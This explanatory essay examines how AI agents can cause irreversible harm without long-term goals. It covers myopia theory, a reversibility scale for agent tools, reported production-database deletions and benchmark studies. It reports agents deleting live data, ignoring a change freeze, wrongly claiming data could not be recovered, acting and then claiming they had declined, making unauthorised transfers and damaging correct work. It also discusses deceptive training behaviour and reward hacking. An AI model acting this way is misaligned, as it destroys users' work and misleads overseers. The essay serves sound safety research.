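# Irreversible AI actions that need no long-term goals

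## What is the claim, and what does "myopic" mean?

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026 with a single command that took nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that PocketOS got all its data back only after Railway recovered it.

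Cases like this bear on an old question in AI safety about how far ahead a system must plan before it is dangerous. Much of the best-known theory concerns systems with distant goals, which might gather power over months or years because power helps with almost any goal. The claim examined here is that a system can cause lasting harm without distant goals, because an action motivated only by the next moment can have an effect that nobody can reverse.

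Far-sighted systems may still be worse. Seizing control of a government presumably takes many coordinated actions, and an AI would have to keep the same aim throughout. That is a sustained pathway to catastrophe, where catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass deaths or the loss of systems that societies depend on. In a one-step pathway, the AI takes a single action, and the remaining steps happen through machines, natural processes or people. Whether one-step pathways exist is a separate question from how much of the total danger they account for, which is harder to answer.

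An action is irreversible if nobody who is able and willing to try can restore the earlier state. By that standard the PocketOS deletion turned out to be reversible, although PocketOS could not have reversed it alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the software tools that AI agents use, and it assesses reversibility from the position of whoever acted. Under this scheme, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without another person's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state, which a backup cannot ensure. For example, a company can delete a message it has published, but people who read it still know what it said.

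Compensating for an effect does not reverse it. A refund compensates a customer, and in an example from *Task-State Governance* (2026), a cancellation message compensates for a mistaken notification, but neither restores what was there before. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends judging an undo function by consequences. Reverting a file on one's own machine, for example, does not retract a release.

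### Steps, episodes and rewards

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions and gets something back from its surroundings. Running a command and answering a user's question are both actions, and a step is one action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training short-sighted agents, defines a step as ending when the environment responds or a reward arrives, because the agent can then base its next choice on something new. One turn of a conversation is a step, whatever its later effects. An episode is one complete task or run, and may contain one step or thousands.

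A reward is a number that scores the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, developers adjust the agent so that its behaviour earns more of it. Usually the agent learns to maximise a sum over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after the next action counts for 7.29. If γ is 0.5, it counts for 1.25. If γ is 0, every term after the first is zero, and the agent takes whichever action gives the largest immediate reward.

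An agent with γ at 0 is myopic in the strictest sense. More broadly, a myopic agent chooses actions only for their results within some short window, and whether that window is a step or an episode matters a great deal. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a setup that shows the difference. One model predicts what a person will end up believing about a question. A second model offers arguments and is rewarded for how far each one shifts the prediction. If the second model is myopic about the step, it puts everything useful into its current argument. If it is myopic only about the episode, it can earn more by splitting its information into small pieces and collecting a reward for each. Both versions disregard what happens after the question is closed, but the episode-myopic one plans ahead and withholds information before that point.

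When an episode was a game of chess or a short chat, it left little room for planning within it. A coding agent in late 2026 can spend one episode on work that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) illustrates why episode length matters by supposing that no AI could seize power for at least six months. An agent that seeks reward only within a shorter episode then has no incentive to work towards a seizure, but this reassurance weakens as episodes lengthen. It can also fail if developers go back and edit the rewards for old episodes, because an agent might then learn to value a number in a database never being changed, which would give it a reason to protect that number indefinitely.

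It can also be hard to tell where an episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive" episode, which is whatever unit developers choose, such as one conversation, from the "incentivized" episode, which is the span over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring consequences. In his example, an agent can each day either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give the 10, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even if developers call each day an episode. When Krueger and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2020, simple agents trained with policy gradients, a basic method, learned to take the 1. Agents trained with other methods may behave differently.

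A short training window also does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. A training run that lasts from January to July cannot directly punish a model for neglecting what happens the following year. It could still produce a model with aims that extend that far, because a model that wants to collect gold coins for ten minutes and one that wants to collect them forever may earn the same reward in a ten-minute exercise. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which means short-sightedness in how the agent chooses. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not ensure it, and the safety argument for myopia is about myopic cognition.

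### Why myopia looked like a route to safety

The argument begins from a worry that AI agents might seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2019) proved that under certain conditions, including symmetries found in many real environments, the best policy for most reward functions tends to keep the agent's options open. Their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they note that designers choose reward functions with some care rather than at random. But the results gave mathematical form to the idea that agents with very different goals might all collect resources and avoid shutdown, because resources widen an agent's options and being switched off removes them.

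Keeping options open brings rewards later, so an agent that gives later rewards no weight gains nothing from it. Such an agent has no reason to use this step to acquire money or computers for the next, or to resist a shutdown that would take away only later rewards. Myopia may help even when an agent does acquire power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) thinks a myopic agent is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

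The larger goal was to prevent deception. An agent with distant goals might behave well throughout training so that developers release it, then act on its real goals after release. Xu and Hubinger reduce this to a toy problem with one button. Pressing it earns 1 unit of reward in the current episode and loses 10 in the next. If the agent gives the next episode a weight of w, pressing is worth 1 − 10w, so it presses when w is below 0.1 and refrains when w is above 0.1. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more later, as an agent does when it fakes good behaviour in training, so the aim is an agent that reliably presses the button.

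Such an agent would also be easier to test. Carlsmith observes that if an agent seeks only reward within the episode, developers can offer it reward for misbehaving and see whether it does, whereas an agent with longer plans might decline the offer and wait. The short-sighted agent would even have a reason to report other AIs' takeover plans if doing so earned it reward within the episode. Hubinger adds that myopia about a single step would be easier to check than myopia about the episode, because an inspector need only find out whether the model plans over several steps at all. Checking for myopia about the episode requires finding out whether the model's planning stops at the episode's boundary, which seems very hard.

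The argument has exceptions, some of which its own proponents found. Xu and Hubinger describe an agent that knows its predecessors reason just as it does. If it doesn't press the button, it can infer that the previous agent didn't either. It then forgoes 1 unit but avoids a loss of 10, so it is 9 units better off in the present episode, without any concern for the future. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing the button takes 10 units from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that point should refrain, even if it cares only about the present episode. Both cases require rather elaborate reasoning. The simple learners in the day-by-day test did not reason this way, but a more capable system might.

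Their other, more basic objection is that anything a system does fits some short-sighted goal, such as "do not press the button". Knowing that an agent is myopic is therefore never enough to tell whether it is safe, because that also depends on what its myopic goal is. Xu and Hubinger doubt that ordinary training would lead to the troublesome goals, which seems plausible, though they present this only as an expectation.

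Carlsmith also expects demand for agents that can take on long-term tasks, such as running factories, because people have long-term objectives. Myopic systems could do parts of that work under human direction, but training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce longer-sighted agents by default.

Even if all these problems were solved, the argument would cover only the harm that an agent does for the sake of a later reward, and an agent can also do harm without seeking one.

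### Why an agent takes the step, and what carries the harm onward

The agent may simply be wrong. Xu and Hubinger imagine a myopic agent whose only goal is to imitate people. It sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that acquiring paperclips is what people do, and starts converting the universe into them. The example is deliberately absurd, but the agent has only made a bad inference and has the means to act on it, with no hidden plan or interest in later rewards. They write that myopia does not make an agent more competent and can help only with the agent's aims. More ordinary errors include mistaking a live system for a test copy or sending a confidential file to the wrong address.

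An agent that fully understands its situation may still take a harmful step because that step earns a high reward. Getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want is usually called reward hacking, and it can happen in a single step. For example, a chatbot that tells users what they already believe, because users rate agreement highly, is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their myopic training method cannot prevent reward hacks that fit inside a single step. Myopia does not help in these cases because the agent still counts the immediate reward.

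An AI system trained to be helpful may also supply malicious code, or the missing detail in a recipe for a poison, when someone asks for it. It can do this with no aim beyond completing the request. The person asking may have a long-term plan, or may not understand what the answer makes possible.

Sometimes nothing more has to happen after the step. If an agent erases the only copy of a hospital's records, the loss is complete when the command finishes. In other cases, the step starts a process that continues without the agent. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, keeps spreading after the agent that released it has shut down. Connected automated systems can pass on a false reading faster than anyone can intervene, and a pathogen multiplies without instructions from whoever released it.

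People can also carry out the harm after the AI has acted, supplying the foresight it lacks. Someone who gets a dangerous answer in a minute may spend the next year buying equipment and recruiting help. The plan has many steps and a distant goal, but only people make it and carry it out, and the AI's part ends with its answer.

Any reason for taking the step can combine with any way the harm spreads. An agent might release a worm by mistake during a security test, because a badly designed score rewarded the number of machines reached, or because a user asked for it. The worm spreads the same way in each case.

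## Which digital actions can be undone?

The damage from an agent's harmful action is easier to limit if someone can undo the action, whatever led the agent to take it. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration, and meeting one does not guarantee the other two. For example, a company may log the old value whenever a customer record changes. But the agent that made a wrong change may lack permission to restore that value, and a customer may already have acted on the new one.

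From these requirements the paper builds a scale of five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
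| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Charging a card when a refund is available | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting a folder that only an administrator can bring back | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Sending an email to a customer | Never act without explicit permission |

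An action's class depends on the actor's position as well as on the action itself. For PocketOS, the deletion looks like R3, since only its hosting company could repair it. R3 also includes changes to passwords and access rights. An edit counts as R1 only if the system confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much harm it does. A mistaken charge can leave someone unable to pay rent until the refund arrives, while many emails do no harm even though the sender can't take them back.

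The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. Under the formal definition of restoration in *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, an action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse, *a*⁻¹, such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as if neither had happened. Compensation only requires that the people affected accept the result as good enough. Engineers have used compensation for decades. *POLAR* (2026) links current recovery methods for agents to the Saga pattern, a 1987 database design by Garcia-Molina and Salem in which each step of a long job has a compensating action that the software runs if a later step fails. *Revisable by Design* calls an action irreversible when no compensation exists or when its cost is prohibitive, so by that definition a larger budget can make an action reversible.

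### How the classes apply to real tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. R4 tools make up 57% of the 203 tools that change anything.

The researchers produced these draft labels with AI help, and two comparisons in the paper give some idea of how reliable they are. One uses the marks that MCP lets a tool's maker apply to show that the tool is read-only, is destructive or reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could, and the two sets of labels differed for 118, about a quarter. The makers' marks implied the more severe class in 85 of those cases and the milder one in 33. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the makers' marks would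 have gone ahead where the registry called for approval, and ten of those were R4 tools marked as read-only. MCP also has no mark for compensable effects. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so the comparison can't show which is right when they differ.

In the second comparison, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, rated 148 and agreed with the draft label for 75. Agreement was high at the ends of the scale, where Sufi kept 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but low in the middle. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, Sufi kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to more severe classes. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowers overall agreement. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise it from 51% to about 74%. But Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches, so neither percentage measures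 accuracy. Still, it seems fairly easy to recognise an action that changes nothing or one that sends information to strangers, and much harder to tell whether an ordinary change can be reversed exactly.

### When restoring the old version does damage

The researchers also tested particular undo procedures, beginning with text files. Suppose software saves a copy of a document at nine o'clock, and an agent then puts a wrong price in the first paragraph. At half past nine, a colleague corrects a date in the last paragraph. At ten, somebody notices the price and restores the nine o'clock copy. This removes the wrong price, but it also removes the colleague's correction, because restoration is meant to return the whole document to its earlier state.

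Let *s* be the document at nine, *a* the agent's edit and *b* the colleague's. By ten o'clock the document is *b*(*a*(*s*)), but everyone wants *b*(*s*), which has only the colleague's edit. Restoring the saved copy always gives *s*, so it works as an inverse of *a* only if nobody has edited the document since the agent did.

Waghmare and Sufi ran this case on four versions of a test file, and restoring the whole copy erased the later work every time. A more cautious procedure, which restores the copy only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit, left both edits in place. A three-way merge worked best, using the saved copy to separate the agent's change from later ones, then removing the agent's change and keeping the later work. When both edits were on the same line, the merge could not separate them and left both in place.

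A similar problem arose with Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code. The registry listed saving a version, called a commit, as restorable because a standard command undoes it. The command worked in the ordinary case, but if another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, it removed that contributor's commit from the history instead of the agent's. If the agent had committed during an unfinished merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record of the merge.

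In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its original state but also destroyed that row. Someone checking only whether the database matched its earlier state would have counted this as a successful recovery.

Closing a browser tab can be undone in some cases but not others. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers. If the page had been saving every keystroke on the user's computer, the text survived in all three. The researchers tested Safari by a different method, so the browser itself may not explain the difference, but the results make it hard to justify labeling "close tab" as simply reversible or irreversible.

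The researchers chose all of these small tests on artificial files to check particular claims. The tests show that some standard undo procedures fail under ordinary conditions, but not how often they fail in practice.

An agent that tries to recover from its own error can cause further harm. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied cases where an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. The cases came from recorded runs of agents built on ten models in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. After such a failure, the agent typically rewrites the code and carries on. If the first attempt placed an order before it crashed, the second may place the order again. Of 143 such failures with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery that was still uncorrected when the run ended. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers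 estimated the rate at 24.6%.

An agent's attempt to undo a mistake can itself cause harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A check for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm.

### What happens if approvals follow the classes

If the classes are useful, a system that uses them to decide when to ask for permission should stop harmful actions without constantly interrupting people. Waghmare and Sufi examined this using 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 runs, attackers had planted instructions in material that the agent would read. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. From the recordings, the researchers worked out where different permission rules would have paused the agent.

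The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie the success to a particular action in 29 of them. A rule that paused only high-severity actions would have caught 9 of those 29 actions, and a simple rule that requires permission before any change would have caught 18. The researchers' own rule would have paused all 29. It treats a call as R4 if the agent has already read something and the call could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list.

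The whole advantage of 11 comes from counting a web page fetch as a possible leak. This is reasonable, since an agent can hide stolen data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted page fetches as ordinary reading instead, the figure fell back to 18.

In the ordinary runs, the researchers' rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule of asking before every change and 1,087 for the high-severity rule. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent completed its task would have gone through without a request. The researchers' rule catches more attacks than the simple rule with almost no extra interruptions, but the simple rule already interrupts people often. The replay cannot show whether people would have read the requests carefully or refused the right ones.

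### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, far below the share of about a fifth that the registry might suggest for agents' actions. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the interface that connects its customers' software to its models, and Claude classified them. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

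The registry's figure counts each tool once, however often agents use it, while Anthropic's counts individual uses. If an agent has five tools and only its email tool is in R4, the registry's method gives 20%. But if the agent makes 124 calls to read and edit files and then sends one email, only 1 of its 125 calls, or 0.8%, is irreversible. The registry also starts from the broadest effect a tool can have, so a tool that can make any change to a database gets a severe label even if most of its uses are harmless.

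The share of tools that act can also be higher when tools are weighted by use. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 published tools by whether they read, reason or act. Tools that act on something outside the agent made up 36.0% of those published but 64.8% of downloads. Downloads don't measure how often tools are called, because a developer may install a tool once and use it a thousand times or never. Only a count of calls can show how often agents take irreversible actions, and Anthropic's is a rare example.

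This estimate of the irreversible share has several weaknesses. Claude judged which calls could be undone, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from checking those judgements against the underlying data. Some of the calls may have been simulations or safety tests. Claude saw each call in isolation, so the estimate might miss a series of individually reversible calls with a lasting combined effect. Long coding jobs with hundreds of file edits make up much of the sample, which probably lowers the irreversible share. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and the data end in early 2026. The share could well rise as agents do more work in sales, finance and customer service.

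Taken at face value, 0.8% is still a large number of actions:

1,000,000 × 0.008 = 8,000

Most of those 8,000 would be messages and transactions that somebody wanted. If one in a thousand were a mistake, a rate chosen only for illustration, every million actions would include eight mistakes that can't be undone. Anthropic also found that a person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, which it treats as an upper limit. If the same held for irreversible calls, at least 2,160 of the 8,000 would involve no person.

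If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, the chance varies by job. An agent that tidies code on a developer's own machine may never take an irreversible action, while one that answers customers takes one with every reply.

### Who holds a copy, and how fast they act

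tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026), an engineering blog post, argues that reversibility belongs to the system in which an action lands and not to the action. Some databases, for instance, use "soft deletes", which hide a record and keep the data. The same command in another database destroys the record. An agent cannot tell which will happen from the command alone, however intelligent it is, and somebody has to supply that information.

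When an agent deletes a backup, the live system keeps running, and the loss matters only when something else goes wrong. An edit or deletion that someone could have repaired from the backup may then be permanent. The backup itself can be recovered only if a second copy exists somewhere the agent could not reach, such as with the hosting company, and someone asks for it before that copy expires.

Completed bank payments can sometimes be recovered, although *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements among irreversible actions. The recipient's bank can often freeze the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* says the bureau asks banks to do this when a fraud victim has sent money within the United States. In 2025 the bureau handled 3,574 such incidents with losses of $833 million, and banks froze $507 million, or 61%. Frozen money must still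 be returned, and the FBI acts only on cases that meet its criteria, so the share of other mistaken payments that can be recovered may be higher or lower. The FBI tells victims to contact their own bank as soon as they recognise the fraud. Once the recipient has moved the money on, there may be nothing left to freeze.

A blockchain transfer has no bank in the middle that could reverse it. A blockchain is a record of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. The balances from before the transfer stay on record for anyone to see, but the sender has no authority to restore them. Normally, only the person who controls the receiving account can return the money.

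In February 2026 an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that usually starts as a joke, to a stranger who had asked for a small donation. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. This error required no long-term goal. The article values the tokens at roughly $250,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because there were few buyers.

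About two weeks earlier, an ordinary payout error at Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, had involved far more money but was much easier to reverse. According to Financial News (2026), Bithumb meant to give customers 2,000 won each, a little over a dollar, but credited them with 2,000 bitcoin each. The credits totaled about 620,000 bitcoin, although the exchange held only 40,000 to 50,000. They existed only as figures in the exchange's own books, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. So Bithumb could correct most of them itself. It blocked withdrawals from the affected accounts after about 40 minutes and recovered 618,212 bitcoin, or 99.7%, according to Report.az's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026).

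Bithumb could not restore everything in this way. The error briefly pushed down the price of bitcoin, and some customers sold at a loss. The exchange offered them 110% of what they had lost. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, puts its payments to users at about 2.5 billion won. The compensation may have left those customers better off than before, but their sales were not reversed.

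Whether a mistake with a key can be undone also depends on timing. A key is a secret string of characters that lets one program use another. If an agent revokes a working key by mistake, the owner can usually restore equivalent access by issuing a new key and installing it wherever the old one was used, though programs that relied on the old key may fail in the meantime. If an agent publishes a key by mistake, the disclosure can't be reversed, but the owner can revoke the key so that it no longer works. This is a complete remedy only if the owner acts before anyone who saw the key has used it.

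Most information can't be revoked once it is published. Deleting a post within seconds may work, but after an hour copies may survive in screenshots, search engines and other people's messages. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4 from the start, so nobody has to guess who has seen it.

The same applies to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. If a developer releases them by mistake, a backup doesn't help, because the developer still has the original file. Withdrawing the file undoes the release only if nobody has downloaded it. After even one download, undoing the release depends on a stranger deleting their copy, and the developer can't reliably check that they did.

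## Why do AI agents carry out destructive actions nobody wanted?

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is unusually well documented because the company's founder and its hosting company both published accounts of it. The accounts differ on some points, but together they explain most of what happened.

PocketOS ran its agent in Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, Crane writes, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the company's system used to test changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the hosting company.

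The agent needed a token, a kind of key, to delete a volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the delete command and the volume's ID. The volume held the live database, which was gone nine seconds later.

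Railway's software required no confirmation. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent's request went to an older interface that, as Abdelwahab explains, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

Crane complained that every Railway token gives its holder full control, but Abdelwahab said Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably have blocked the deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do.

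The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane restored the service from the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

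The deleted data could be recovered. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, Leib (2026) quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, too late to help the rental companies on Saturday. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies off site in case of disasters. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which copy Railway used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

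When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken. The rule it quoted at greatest length forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a Git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, although its purpose clearly did.

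This text, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an action will usually give a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action. The agent also described the deletion as irreversible, which turned out to be wrong.

### Other deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit made a similar mistake about permanence. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, and that it had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

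The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. He tried anyway and it worked, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but the details of what the agent wrote come from Lemkin. The agent had been able to reach the live database while doing development work, and Replit responded by automatically separating development from the live database.

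In a case from September 2026, a developer blamed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for deleting 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The case rests on the developer's account alone, and the developer has since removed the Reddit post that made the claim. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent had written a script that failed to recognise certain links in Windows. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies these links as junctions, which look like folders but point to a folder somewhere else. A script that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can delete everything in the folder the junction points to.

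If the account is right, the agent misunderstood how Windows stores links, and it had permission to delete anything the developer could. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, which a developer would normally use to restore the files, so recovery would depend on a copy kept elsewhere.

AI agents have repeatedly been wrong about what a command would delete. In August 2026, an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, attributes another loss that month to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

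The lost television edit may not belong on this list. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, a reality show. The production company had reportedly given the agent access to the server, and hundreds of days of work were lost (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the launch slipped into 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody had reported what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server, so even if an agent was involved, we can't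 tell what it misunderstood.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that agents sometimes destroy things nobody asked them to touch, but not how often, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Twenty reported deletions in a year would be a rate of one in 50,000 if agents completed a million comparable tasks, and one in 50 million if they completed a billion. The number of deletions is uncertain too, because a company that loses data may not disclose it, and a developer who quickly restores a folder from a backup has little reason to post about it.

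Reports also leave out cases where a permission setting stopped an agent from deleting something, or where the agent paused to ask. So they can't show whether agents are more careless than people. If TV4 is right, a person destroyed months of work in much the same way, and the story spread widely because people thought an AI had done it.

The first account of an incident tends to spread furthest. Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, and it had more than 6.8 million views within days. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" among the effects. Leib's report covers the recovery but wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product and gives a date for the deletion that is a day late. An incident count based on records like these would include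 some losses that people later reversed.

Controlled studies avoid some of these problems because researchers decide how many times an agent faces a choice and record every outcome, including the uneventful ones.

### Do agents know when not to act?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. In the other, the researchers changed one thing, such as a detail in the request or a database record, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent earns credit only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Choosing at random whether to act would score at most 25%.

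The researchers tested 17 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the mean was 45.7%. On average, the models went ahead on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have done. They were good at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool and much worse at noticing that two pieces of evidence conflicted.

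In the tasks where the agent should have held back, it did so and explained why in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user anything was wrong, and in 19.7% it went ahead. In the most troubling 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined.

When a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, the agent should check that the new booking is possible before it cancels the old one. In one such task, seven models cancelled first and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The agent's reply may sincerely report a real obstacle, but a user who reads that the agent could not proceed may reasonably think the old ticket is still valid.

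This failure was concentrated in a few models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acted and then claimed to have held back in 10.1% and 8.6% of the runs where the task was to change something. Both also made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying transfers was missing. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

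Agents were barely more careful when an action changed something than when they were only writing a report. They refused or asked for clarification in 63.0% of the first kind of task and 62.0% of the second, a difference well within chance.

An automated process built the tasks, and each model attempted each one once. Three human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed, so bad tasks probably explain little of the result. But half of the tasks call for restraint, which is surely a far higher share than in ordinary work, so a 19.7% failure rate on those tasks does not mean agents go wrong in a fifth of real jobs.

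### What agents do when someone wrongly blames them

The second study, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), uses 365 tasks in which an agent has finished its work correctly, but a message or a note in the project's files then blames that work for a problem it didn't cause. The agent can find evidence that its work is sound, such as a record of who approved it, but it can't access the fact that would settle the matter. It should leave the work alone and ask for the missing information. The accusation never specifies a remedy, so any change is the agent's own choice.

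In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's certificate setting for a mismatch. The setting is correct, and no replacement certificate exists, so removing the setting would end secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged this and removed it anyway. Three other models, given the same evidence, kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed 60 connections to the site. All 60 succeeded with the setting in place and failed without it.

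Of 14 models running in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.06%. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

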